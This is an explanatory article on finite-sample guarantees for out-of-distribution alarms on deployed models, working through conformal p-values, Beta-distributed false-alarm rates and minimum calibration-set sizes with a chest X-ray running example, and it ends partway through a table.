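# Finite-sample guarantees for out-of-distribution alarms on deployed models

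## What is an out-of-distribution alarm, and what does a false-alarm certificate promise?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) alarm is a rule that warns the users of a machine-learning model when an input does not look like the data the model was built for. Such alarms exist because most models have no way to reject an input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier whose only labels are "normal" and "pneumonia" and which may give one of them to a knee X-ray.

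Alarms also go off on ordinary inputs. Every false alarm takes up a radiologist's time, and people who see too many of them learn to dismiss them. A false-alarm certificate states an upper limit on how often false alarms happen, the confidence with which that limit holds, and the assumptions behind both.

A hospital might use a chest X-ray model to read 200 images a day, all frontal views of adults, and accept an alarm on at most 1% of ordinary images. This ceiling is called the alarm budget, written α, and at α = 1% it allows an average of two false alarms a day. An image is ordinary, or in-distribution, if it comes from the population that a chosen set of reference images represents. Lateral views, limb radiographs sent to the wrong queue and chest images of small children fall outside that population. Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025), in *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in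 Chest X-ray Imaging*, built a detector for lateral views mixed in with frontal ones.

### How to build an alarm

The developer first freezes the model, because retraining would change the numbers it computes. The developer then chooses a score, which gives each input a number that is larger when the input looks less like the reference data. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far an image's features, the numbers the network computes just before its final layer, lie from the average features of the reference images. It gives more weight to deviations in directions where the reference images vary little. *AT-CXR* (2025), a triage system for chest X-rays, checks each new image against a fixed reference set in this way. Other scores use the model's output. The maximum softmax probability is the probability the model assigns to its most likely label. A low value suggests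 an unusual input, so the score is the negative of this probability. The energy score combines all the raw outputs of the final layer into one number.

The developer then needs a calibration set of ordinary images that were not used to train the model or the score. Training images tend to have smaller scores than new images because the network was fitted to them, so a threshold based on them would be too low. The developer picks a threshold near the top of the range of calibration scores. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, defines the rule as a function that equals 1 (alarm) if the score reaches the threshold and 0 if it does not. Whether a score exactly at the threshold should count matters only where scores can tie.

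A threshold set by rule of thumb can cause far more false alarms than expected. Zamzmi and colleagues used the three-sigma rule from industrial quality control, which flags any image whose score lies more than three standard deviations from the mean of the training images. If scores followed a bell curve, the rule would flag 0.27% of ordinary images. On chest X-rays, it flagged about 1% to 6% of them, depending on the features and the score. On CT slices, with the features that the team judged best, it flagged about 15%, which would mean 30 false alarms a day at 200 images a day.

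### One image or a stream

The alarm described so far checks one image at a time, whereas a drift alarm flags a change in the distribution of a batch or stream. It can go off even when no single image looks odd, for instance after a new scanner has made every image slightly brighter. Zamzmi and colleagues simulated a clinic with 100 images a day for 60 days and, halfway through, raised the share of foreign images from at most 1% to a few per cent. The three-sigma rule caught foreign chest images well one at a time but did poorly on daily averages, because a few odd images barely change the average. A cumulative sum chart, which adds up each day's deviation from a target until the total crosses a limit, detected the change within two days.

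A hospital can count false alarms per image for a single-image alarm, but has to count them per day or per year of monitoring for a drift alarm. The alarm unit is whatever false alarms are counted per, and a buyer can learn very little from a false-alarm rate without knowing its unit. In the running example, the unit is the image.

### Two rates, and what a sample reveals about them

The false-alarm rate is the probability that a new in-distribution case sets off the alarm. The detection rate is the probability that the alarm goes off when the input or stream is out of distribution. Raising the threshold lowers both, so a low false-alarm rate alone doesn't show that an alarm works. In the CT test, one version of the alarm went off on only 1.1% of the ordinary slices, close to the hospital's false-alarm budget, but it was nearly useless because it went off on only 1.4% of the foreign ones.

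Certificates address the false-alarm rate because a hospital can bound it using only ordinary images, which it has in abundance. Bounding the detection rate would require knowledge of every kind of out-of-distribution input that might turn up. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, state that no theoretical guarantee of detection is possible without prior information about those inputs.

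The false-alarm rate also differs from the share of alarms that are false. In a week with no foreign images, every alarm is false, even if the false-alarm rate is far below 1%.

Both rates are properties of a whole population, and a finite sample can only estimate them. Suppose the hospital tests its alarm on 100 ordinary images and observes no false alarms. If the true rate is p and the images are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 37% for p = 1% and almost 5% for p = 3%. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate near 3%, which would mean six false alarms a day where the hospital had planned for two.

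Larger calibration sets shrink the gap between the suggested and true false-alarm rates but don't eliminate it. *FARE* (2026), a paper on forensic tests for image generators, gives an example in which the threshold is the 50th largest of 10,000 calibration scores, which suggests a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Over repeated draws of the calibration set, the true rate at that threshold falls between 0.371% and 0.647% in 95% of cases.

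### Ten sorted scores

The mathematics of certificates rests on sorting. Say that ten ordinary chest X-rays receive the following scores, in order of arrival:

3.4, 2.1, 5.0, 1.7, 2.8, 6.3, 2.2, 4.1, 3.0, 3.9

Sorted from smallest to largest they are:

1.7, 2.1, 2.2, 2.8, 3.0, 3.4, 3.9, 4.1, 5.0, 6.3

The sorted values are called order statistics. The first is 1.7, the ninth is 5.0 and the tenth is 6.3.

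If the hospital sets its threshold at 6.3, the alarm goes off when a new image scores higher than all ten existing scores. The new score can fall in any of eleven places: below 1.7, between 1.7 and 2.1, and so on up to above 6.3. If the new image comes from the same population as the other ten, each place is equally likely, so the probability of an alarm is 1/11, or about 9%. With a threshold of 5.0, it would be 2/11. These probabilities don't depend on the shape of the score distribution, because the calculation uses only ranks.

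The conformal p-value expresses the same idea for each new image. It is the rank of the new score among the calibration scores, counted from the top, divided by the number of calibration cases plus one. A new score of 4.5 has two calibration scores above it, so it ranks third and its p-value is 3/11. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package for this procedure, states that raising an alarm when the p-value is at most α keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α. With ten calibration images, the p-value cannot fall below 1/11, so an alarm with α set to 1% would never go off.

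The figure of 1/11 is a marginal guarantee, meaning that it is an average over all the sets of ten images the hospital might have drawn. The hospital has drawn one set and will use one threshold, 6.3, and the true false-alarm rate at that threshold could be 2% or 20%. A calibration-conditional guarantee applies to the set the hospital actually drew. The true rate at the largest of ten scores exceeds p only if all ten images fell in the lower 1 − p of the population, which has probability (1 − p)¹⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 26%. The hospital can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that its false-alarm rate is at most 26%, which is a valid certificate but a very weak one.

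### The two numbers in the certificate

The general form has the same two ingredients. The hospital fixes the budget α and a failure probability δ, and chooses its threshold by a procedure for which

P( false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The guarantee involves two probabilities. The false-alarm rate, limited by α, is the probability that the next ordinary image raises an alarm once the threshold is fixed. The outer probability, set by δ, is taken over the draw of the calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the same formula as a δ chance of drawing a calibration set that leads to an error rate above α.

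*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) interprets the guarantee as valid for at least a fraction 1 − δ of researchers. If 1,000 hospitals each draw their own calibration set from the same population and follow the same procedure with α = 1% and δ = 5%, on average no more than 50 of them will have a true false-alarm rate above 1%. A hospital cannot tell from its calibration set alone whether its own rate is above 1%.

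Even at a true false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, with independent images, the hospital would see five or more false alarms on about one day in twenty. So δ does not mean that the hospital will see two or fewer false alarms on 95% of days, and one day with five or more does not refute the certificate.

### Independence and exchangeability

Data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when every case comes from the same population and knowing some cases doesn't help predict the others. Exchangeability requires only that every ordering of the sequence be equally likely, so i.i.d. data are always exchangeable. Images that a hospital draws at random from a finite archive, without putting them back, are exchangeable but not independent, because each draw changes what remains.

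The argument that led to 1/11 needs only exchangeability, because it uses only the fact that the new score is equally likely to hold any rank. The argument that led to 26% multiplied ten probabilities together, which requires independence. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates explain that a high-confidence guarantee works only if the quantiles of the calibration scores (the values below which given shares of the scores lie) settle close to those of the population. Exchangeability alone does not ensure this. Suppose one coin toss decides whether scanner A or scanner B supplies every calibration and future image. Before the toss, each image is equally likely to come from either scanner, and reshuffling the images changes nothing, so the sequence is exchangeable. Yet even a million calibration scores would approximate the quantiles of one scanner's scores, not those of the mixed population.

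Repeat patients also break independence in real archives. The public chest X-ray collection that Zamzmi and colleagues used holds 112,120 images of 30,805 people, an average of more than three each. If the 100 images in the silent test came from 25 patients, with four images each, and all four always received the same verdict, the test would amount to 25 independent trials. The highest true rate compatible with it, by the same 5% criterion, would rise from about 3% to about 11%. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) gives factories the corresponding advice to calibrate on the batch or specimen when images share one. It also makes validity depend on a fixed scoring pipeline and on calibration scores that represent the future normal population.

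### Two meanings of "out of distribution"

Researchers use the phrase "out-of-distribution" (OOD) in two senses, and the certificate applies to only one of them. Magesh and colleagues use "outlier detection" to mean determining whether an input comes from the training distribution. They use "OOD detection" to mean determining whether a given model's output can be trusted, which depends on the model as well as the image. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction and call the inputs that a model gets wrong "out of model scope".

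A model can answer correctly on an out-of-distribution input, and it can also be wrong on an ordinary one. Guérin and colleagues brightened the photographs in a standard test set until a classifier's accuracy fell from about 94% to about 80%. An alarm on the brightened photographs that the classifier still labelled correctly would have blocked good answers. The classifier had also mislabelled about 6% of the original photographs, which were not unusual.

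Common scores do not cleanly answer either question. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that these scores measure whether an image has atypical features or leaves the model unsure of its label. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, so it never had to tell cats from dogs. When they showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the training classes barely better than chance.

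In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal features of two chest X-ray classifiers while leaving all 18 outputs unchanged to within rounding error. A batch monitor on the features raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor on the outputs raised none. The feature monitor correctly detected a change, but that change had no effect on any diagnosis.

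In the certificate for the hospital's alarm, "ordinary" means belonging to the calibration population, so the certificate concerns outlier detection. Stopping an ordinary X-ray counts as a false alarm even if the model was about to misread it. The certificate also remains correct if the alarm stays silent while the model misreads an ordinary X-ray.

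## How does a guarantee on average differ from a guarantee for the calibration set in hand?

With the threshold at the highest of ten scores, the false-alarm rate averages about 9% across calibration sets, but the hospital can certify only that the rate for the set in hand is at most 26%. The gap between the two figures shrinks as the calibration set grows, and a short formula gives its size for any number of images.

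### The guarantee on average

For n calibration scores and a new image with score S, Magesh and colleagues write the conformal p-value as

p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least S) / (n + 1).

The 1 in the numerator counts the new score itself. The alarm goes off when p ≤ α.

As with the ten scores, the score of an ordinary new image is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n + 1 if the images are exchangeable and no scores tie. The alarm goes off when the rank is at most (n + 1)α. The number of such ranks, ℓ, is (n + 1)α rounded down to a whole number, so the probability of a false alarm is ℓ/(n + 1), which is at most α. Ties raise p by increasing the count in its numerator, so they only make alarms rarer.

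The same rule can be written as a threshold. The p-value is at most α exactly when fewer than ℓ calibration scores reach S, that is, when S is higher than the ℓ-th highest calibration score. With 99 calibration images and α = 1%, (n + 1)α equals 1, so ℓ is 1 and the alarm goes off when a new image scores higher than all 99. With 999 images, ℓ is 10 and the threshold is the tenth-highest score.

This argument treats both the calibration set and the new image as random. It would describe a hospital that collected 99 new ordinary images before every reading. In the long run, that hospital would see false alarms on exactly 1% of ordinary images, because its lucky and unlucky thresholds would average out. A hospital that keeps one threshold for a year doesn't get this averaging. Magesh and colleagues point out that earlier OOD alarms with a proven false-alarm rate guaranteed that rate only on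 average.

### The rate at one fixed threshold

Once the hospital has its calibration set, the threshold is fixed. To find how the true false-alarm rate varies from one possible calibration set to another, we can give each calibration image a second number, U, which is the share of the population of ordinary images that scores higher. An image with U = 0.03 has a higher score than 97% of ordinary images.

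If scores are continuous, so that ties have probability zero, U is uniform between 0 and 1. For example, the probability that U is at most 0.03 is the probability that the image belongs to the top 3% of the population, which is 3%, and the same reasoning applies to every other value. The distribution of U therefore doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution, which is why *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* can treat all conformal scores as uniform without losing generality.

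Higher scores have smaller values of U, so the ℓ-th highest score has the ℓ-th smallest U. For the image that sets the threshold, U is the share of ordinary images that score above the threshold, which is the true false-alarm rate, R. Therefore, R is the ℓ-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers.

The rest is counting. R is larger than some value r exactly when fewer than ℓ of the n uniform numbers fall at or below r. Each of them does so with probability r, independently of the others. Hence

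P(R > r) = P(at most ℓ − 1 successes in n independent trials with success probability r).

For ℓ = 1 the right-hand side is (1 − r)ⁿ, which gave 26% for ten images. For general ℓ it is a binomial sum, and the distribution with these tail probabilities is the Beta distribution Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ). Its mean is ℓ/(n + 1), so the marginal guarantee describes only the mean of this distribution, not its spread.

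Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) brought this result into conformal prediction, and Bates and colleagues restated it for outlier alarms. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) proves it compactly using uniform order statistics. Vovk traces the mathematics to work on tolerance regions by Wilks, Scheffé and Tukey in the 1940s. Classical statisticians already distinguished a region that contains a stated share of the population on average from one that contains at least that share with a stated confidence. When scores can tie, the Beta distribution no longer gives the exact probabilities, but it still gives valid upper limits on the chance of a high false-alarm rate.

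The counting step uses independence, but Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, cite a proof by Marques that exchangeability is enough if the rate means the long-run share of alarms in the stream that actually arrives. Suppose a single coin toss assigns every image, past and future, to scanner A or scanner B. If the result is A, the alarm's rate on A's images follows the Beta law, but its rate on a mixture of both scanners does not. Ramos and colleagues also distinguish two ways the law can fail. A shift in future images changes the false-alarm rate but not the threshold, while dependence among the calibration images changes the distribution of the threshold itself.

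### A 1% alarm with 99, 999 and 9,999 images

The table applies the formula to the running example. In each row, the hospital uses the conventional threshold, the ℓ-th highest score, and the marginal guarantee holds exactly.

| Calibration images | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Share of calibration sets with a true rate above 1% | Rate that 5% of sets exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | highest score | 1% | 37% | 3.0% |
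| 999 | 10th highest | 1% | 46% | 1.6% |
| 9,999 | 100th highest | 1% | 49% | 1.2% |

The 37% is 0.99⁹⁹, the probability that none of the 99 calibration images scores in the top 1% of the population. When that happens, more than 1% of future images score above the highest calibration score.

At the conventional threshold, the share of calibration sets with a true false-alarm rate above 1% rises toward one half as the hospital collects more images. With 99 images, the distribution of the true rate is lopsided. Half of all sets have a rate below 0.7%, and a minority with much higher rates pulls the average up to 1%. With more images, the distribution becomes nearly symmetric around 1%, so close to half of the sets exceed it. More images also make the excess smaller. At 200 images a day, one hospital in twenty would get at least about six false alarms a day with 99 calibration images, about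 three with 999, and a little over two with 9,999.

Bates and colleagues illustrate the spread with sets of 100 and 1,600 cases. With 100 cases and a budget of 10%, they see a non-negligible chance (between 5% and 6% by the binomial formula) that the true rate exceeds 15%. With 1,600 cases, a rate above 12% is very unlikely (about 0.5%). At a budget of 1%, however, a rate above 1.5% remains quite possible even with 1,600 cases (about 3%). This last chance is so large because the spread of the rate, relative to its mean, is roughly 1/√(nα), where nα is the expected number of calibration scores in the alarm region. With 1,600 cases, nα is 160 at a budget of 10% but only 16 at 1%, so a strict budget removes most of the advantage of a large set.

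A certificate needs a stricter threshold. The hospital sets the threshold at the ℓth-highest calibration score, using the largest ℓ for which the probability of a true rate above 1% is at most δ. With 999 images and δ = 5%, ℓ is 5, because the fifth-highest score gives a rate above 1% for only 2.9% of calibration sets, while the sixth-highest does so for more than 6%. With 9,999 images, the hospital can use the 84th-highest score. With 99, it has no usable threshold, because even the highest score gives a rate above 1% for 37% of calibration sets.

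Raising the threshold from the tenth-highest to the fifth-highest of 999 calibration scores means that foreign images scoring between the two no longer trigger an alarm. The false-alarm rate now averages 0.5%, half of the 1% the hospital allows, which leaves a margin in case the calibration set is an unlucky one. With 9,999 calibration images, the stricter threshold gives an average of 0.84%, so the margin is much smaller.

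Several groups have arrived at this adjustment. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, calls it the small-sample beta correction and uses it for classifiers calibrated once before deployment. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, developed it for engineering models, where each data point may require an expensive simulation. Both start from the exact Beta law, which matters for small budgets. Vovk also gives a simpler bound that adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the nominal rate. For the conventional 1% threshold with 999 images and δ = 5%, the simpler bound limits the true rate to 4.9%, while the exact calculation limits it to 1.6%. The simpler bound is looser because it allows for as much random variation as an event with probability one half, and rare events vary far less.

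### An experiment on tissue images

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) measured this spread on medical data in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, which was published in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* in 2026. They trained a classifier on 10,000 small patches of stained colon tissue to assign each patch to one of nine tissue types, two of them associated with colorectal cancer. They then divided the remaining patches into two parts. They split one part into many small calibration sets of up to 200 patches, calibrated the classifier separately on each, and used the other part to measure how each calibrated version performed.

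They studied prediction sets, which are lists of tissue types that should contain the correct one. Coverage is the share of patches whose list contains the correct type, and the target was 90%. Averaged over calibration sets, coverage was above 90%, as the marginal guarantee requires. But 19% of the calibration sets with ten patches gave coverage below 85%. This shortfall disappeared only with sets of 200 patches.

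Prediction sets and alarms follow the same law because both compare a new score with a threshold, which is a high-ranking calibration score. A prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold, so it misses the correct label exactly when that label's score is above it. Likewise, a false alarm occurs exactly when an ordinary image's score is above the threshold. Coverage below 85% therefore corresponds to a false-alarm rate above 15%.

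The Beta law closely matches the results of the experiment. With ten cases and α = 10%, ℓ is 1, and the probability of a miss rate above 15% is 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%. That probability falls to 11% with 50 cases and to between 1% and 2% with 200. For 30 cases, Ramos and colleagues calculate a 15% chance of coverage below 85% and a 4% chance of coverage below 80%. The law doesn't depend on the data or the model, so a hospital can calculate these chances for its own alarm before it collects any images.

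### Are conditional guarantees useful only for very large sets?

Kladny and colleagues use the experiment to argue that, contrary to a common reading of conformal prediction, ten calibration cases are not as good as a thousand. A clinician may think they are because defenders of the method often mention that its guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size. But the guarantee describes an average over many calibration sets as well as many patients, so a clinic would have to recalibrate again and again on fresh data to benefit from it. Clinics calibrate once, or rarely, and apply the same threshold to patient after patient. They need a good average over patients for that one threshold, and the marginal guarantee doesn't limit how bad that average can be for an unlucky calibration set.

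This argument is correct for an alarm, and the table above supports it. Kladny and colleagues also make a more debatable claim. They acknowledge Vovk's calibration-conditional guarantee but hold that it becomes useful only for very large calibration sets, which clinics may be unable to obtain.

"Very large" is a fair description of the calibration set needed if the clinic keeps the conventional threshold. With a 90% target, the clinic can then be 95% sure that coverage is at least about 74% with ten cases, 83% with 50 and 86% with 200. To be equally sure of coming within one percentage point of the target, it would need roughly 2,500 cases.

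A clinic can instead move the threshold until the guarantee reaches 90%. Kladny and colleagues write that their arguments do not generally apply to three families of methods: learn-then-test, PAC (probably approximately correct) confidence sets and risk-controlling prediction sets. All three build the failure probability δ into the choice of threshold, as the certificate for the hospital's alarm does. The arguments therefore do not generally apply to the procedure that a hospital should use.

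Their experiment used calibration sets of 10, 50 and 200 cases. With 10, no threshold gives at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence, because even using the highest score as the threshold gives less than 90% coverage with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. With 50, the second-highest score is enough. With 200, the clinic can use the thirteenth-highest score instead of the conventional twentieth, which raises average coverage from 90% to 93.5% but makes the lists of tissue types somewhat longer. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for 100 cases. At the conventional threshold, they found that around 46% of calibrated models fell short of 90% coverage and around 10% fell below 86%. After they moved the threshold, at least 95% of models met the target, but the prediction intervals were wider.

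A useful conditional guarantee at 90% confidence takes dozens of cases or a few hundred, not thousands. The objection is stronger when the false-alarm budget is strict. With a 1% budget, 200 images are too few, because even a threshold set at the highest calibration score has a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of exceeding the budget.

Data scarcity is also less of a problem for alarms than for diagnoses. Kladny and colleagues discuss expert-labelled data, which are expensive, whereas an alarm needs ordinary images without disease labels. The hospital in the running example reads 999 images in five days. Someone must still confirm that they belong to the intended population, and repeat patients reduce the number of independent cases. A hospital that wants an alarm for a rare examination could still face the shortage Kladny and colleagues describe.

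### What 95% confidence means for one hospital

Suppose the hospital draws 999 images, sets its threshold at the fifth-highest score and writes "at most 1%, with 95% confidence" in its certificate. The 95% refers to the random draw of the calibration set. Once the set is drawn, the true false-alarm rate is fixed but unknown. To put a probability on that rate, the hospital would need a prior view of which rates are plausible, which the certificate doesn't include.

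If the calibration set was unlucky, the threshold is too low for as long as the hospital uses that set. Bates and colleagues calculate that the p-values of any two ordinary images have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration images, because both images are compared with the same calibration scores. With 999 calibration images the correlation is only about 0.001, but it applies to every pair of images, so its effect does not average out as the alarm reads more of them.

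Recalibrating on new data can also produce a wrong certificate. If the hospital recalibrates 20 times on independent data, each time with a true failure probability of 5%, the probability that at least one certificate is wrong is 64%. The probability is the same for a chain of 20 hospitals that each calibrate once. An organisation that wants 95% confidence that all 20 certificates are correct has to choose a smaller δ for each.

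Even when the true false-alarm rate exceeds the 1% budget, the excess may be small. With the threshold at the fifth-highest of 999 scores, 2.9% of calibration sets give a true rate above 1%, but fewer than one in 1,000 give a rate above 1.5%. A hospital that exceeded the budget would most likely have slightly more than two false alarms a day. With the conventional threshold and 99 images, however, about 14% of hospitals would have a rate above 2%, double the budget.

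A hospital cannot estimate its threshold's true false-alarm rate by counting alarms on the calibration images, because the choice of threshold fixes that count in advance. Exactly four of the 999 scores lie above the fifth-highest, whatever the true rate is. Zwart recommends freezing the threshold and then testing it on a separate sample. With the threshold frozen, the number of false alarms in an independent sample follows a binomial distribution, so standard confidence limits apply.

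The error rate measured in such a test still differs from the true rate. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) explains that the finite calibration set determines the true rate, and the finite test set adds random error to the measurement. Vovk's spam detection experiment includes both effects. He calibrated a classifier on 999 messages with a target error rate of 5% and tested it on 1,000 others. Over eight random splits of the data, the observed error rate ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%. He noted that other splits usually produced fewer errors, and the eight were not fully independent because they reused the same messages.

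Vovk also observes that calibration and testing lead to almost the same formula. For a threshold set at the fifth-highest of 999 calibration scores, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 0.91%. A hospital that tested a frozen threshold on 999 new images and saw four false alarms would calculate the same limit. Seeing 17 or more would give it good reason to doubt its certificate, since a threshold with a true rate of 1% produces that many in fewer than 3% of such tests.

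## How many calibration cases does a certificate need?

At a 1% budget and 95% confidence, a hospital can't certify any threshold with 99 ordinary images. With 999, it can certify its fifth-highest score as the threshold. The minimum number of images needed for a certificate is between 99 and 999.

### The smallest usable set

The strictest rule based on a calibration set's scores is to raise an alarm only when a new image scores higher than every calibration image. If the false-alarm rate under this rule is too likely to exceed the budget, the same is true for any other calibration score used as the threshold, because a lower threshold raises at least as many false alarms.

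As with the ten scores, the true false-alarm rate at the highest of n scores exceeds α only if no calibration image belongs to the top α of the population, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. A certificate requires

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For α = 1% and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the hospital needs 299 images. With 298, the probability of an unlucky set is 5.004%, slightly above the 5% limit, so the certificate fails.

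| Budget α | Minimum for the marginal guarantee | Minimum at 95% confidence | Minimum at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 49 | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The marginal minimum is 1/α − 1, because the conformal p-value cannot fall below 1/(n + 1). The minimum for 95% confidence is about three times as large. For small budgets, −ln(1 − α) is close to α, so n is roughly ln(1/δ)/α, and ln(1/δ) is about 3 when δ = 0.05. By the same approximation, moving from 95% to 99% confidence requires about 50% more images, while halving the budget doubles the number.

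Reports can easily quote a marginal false-positive bound where a reader would expect a bound for the specific threshold in use. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026), which describes a way to embed detectable evidence in generated text, sets its detection threshold at the largest of 512 calibration scores and derives a false-positive bound of 1/513, or 0.19%. This marginal bound is an average over calibration sets. For the threshold from a single calibration set, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.58%.

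### Tolerance limits and Neyman–Pearson classification

The calculation comes from manufacturing. Walter Shewhart, a pioneer of quality control, wanted ways to make guarantees about mass-produced parts. The statistician Samuel Wilks developed tolerance limits, which are bounds computed from a sample that contain a stated share of all production with a stated confidence. In 1941 he published a method for finding the sample size they require. An engineer who measures 59 parts can be 95% confident that at most 5% of all parts produced are larger than the largest one measured, whatever the distribution of sizes. The hospital's certificate gives the same guarantee about scores.

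Researchers in machine learning reached the formula through hypothesis testing. A Neyman–Pearson classifier, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, limits how often one kind of error occurs and makes the other as rare as possible within that limit. For an alarm, the limited error is the false alarm and the other is the missed foreign image. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, gave a procedure for any classifier that produces a score. It holds back some cases from the class that needs protection, scores them with the trained classifier, and picks one of the sorted scores as the threshold.

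Their simulation shows why a margin is necessary. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each, about half from the protected class, and aimed to misclassify at most 5% of that class. The usual practice is to choose the lowest threshold that misclassifies at most 5% of the protected cases in the data. This gave a true error rate above 5% in about half of the data sets, in line with the Beta law. Five-fold cross-validation failed about as often, because it also matches an estimated rate to the target without a margin. With the new procedure, the true rate stayed below 5% in at least 95% of the data sets.

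Tong and colleagues swap two of the sample sizes they quote. Their formula gives 29 cases for a 10% ceiling at 95% confidence and 45 for a 5% ceiling at 90% confidence.

The minimum applies only to the held-back calibration cases. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the guarantee places no requirement on the amount of training data. More training images may improve the score and so reduce missed detections, but they can't replace calibration images.

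When the protected class is rare, the formula can rule out a low limit on the miss rate. Tong and colleagues analysed 6,365 historical observations used to predict state-led mass killings, of which only 60 preceded one. If half of those 60 are held back for calibration, no threshold can certify a miss rate below 7.4%, even at 90% confidence. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) applies the same minimum sample requirement to each severity class it protects, so the rarest of those classes limits the guarantee a study can give. An alarm on chest X-rays can meet the requirement more easily because its protected class is ordinary images, which are plentiful.

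### A procedure for any number of images

A hospital with more than the minimum can choose a lower threshold by the following steps.

1. Fix α and δ, freeze the model and the score, and compute the scores of the n calibration images.
2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. For ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on, calculate the probability that a Binomial(n, α) variable is at least ℓ.
4. Find the largest ℓ for which this probability is at least 1 − δ, and use the ℓ-th highest score as the threshold.
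5. Raise an alarm only when a new score is strictly greater than the threshold.
6. If no ℓ qualifies, issue no certificate.

The binomial variable counts the calibration images that are in the top α of the population. If there are at least ℓ of them, the ℓ-th highest calibration score is also in that top share, and at most α of ordinary images can exceed it. With 299 images and α = 1%, the hospital expects about three in the top 1%. The probability of at least one is 95.05%, which is just enough, but the probability drops to 80.1% for at least two, so the second-highest score does not qualify.

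When no rank qualifies, the hospital can collect more images, raise α or accept less confidence, but it has to say which it did. For example, if it reported the highest score from 150 images as a "1% threshold" with 95% confidence, the data would support only 78% confidence.

Several groups use slightly different versions of this procedure. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to data in multidimensional arrays, with α and δ both set to 10% by default. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) uses it to detect images that an attacker has subtly altered. Its calibration set contains 50,000 normal images, enough to support a budget as low as 0.006% at 95% confidence.

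Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, express the same rule through conformal p-values. They leave the p-value unchanged and search for a cutoff below α that makes the guarantee hold for the one calibration set the user has. They illustrate the method with a 5% false-alarm limit, 90% confidence, and sets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 cases. By the exact formula, the thresholds for these sets can be the 2nd-, 41st- and 472nd-highest scores, with average false-alarm rates of 2.0%, 4.1% and 4.7%. Their comparison of detectors instead sets each threshold from the false-alarm rate measured on the test images, so it doesn't show how many detections a user would lose with the certified threshold.

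### Why the alarm needs a strict inequality

Scores can tie when a system rounds or caps them. If scores are capped at 10 and 3% of ordinary images reach the cap, the highest score among 299 calibration images will almost certainly be 10. An alarm that goes off at a score of *at least* 10 would then flag 3% of ordinary images, three times the certified ceiling, while one that requires a score *above* 10 would never go off.

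The strict rule therefore keeps the certificate valid, and the proof in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* does not assume continuous scores. Let q be the lowest score exceeded by at most a share α of ordinary images. The share scoring q *or more* is at least α, and ties at q can make it larger. So the chance that at least ℓ calibration scores reach q is at least as high as the binomial calculation gives. When they do, the threshold is q or higher, and at most a share α of ordinary images exceed it. Ties can only make the alarm more conservative, but an alarm that stays silent, like the one in the example, has no practical use, and the remedy is a score with finer resolution.

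### What 299 images buy

The hospital in the running example reads 299 images in a day and a half. If it sets the threshold at the highest score among them, it can certify a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, or two false alarms a day. The expected rate is 1/300, or two false alarms every three days. Across calibration sets, the middle 90% of true rates run from 0.017% (about one false alarm a month) to just under 1% (about two a day), and the certificate is the same whichever set the hospital uses.

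An overly strict threshold makes the alarm detect fewer out-of-distribution images. With the minimum number of calibration images, the threshold also depends entirely on the most unusual one. If a lateral view is included by mistake and scores far above the rest, the threshold rises to that score, and the alarm may then miss most lateral views. The certificate remains correct because a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms.

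With more images, the hospital can use a lower-ranking score and bring the average rate closer to the ceiling. The next table gives the certified threshold for α = 1% and δ = 5%.

| Calibration images | Days of reading | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1.5 | highest score | 0.33% |
| 473 | 2.4 | 2nd highest | 0.42% |
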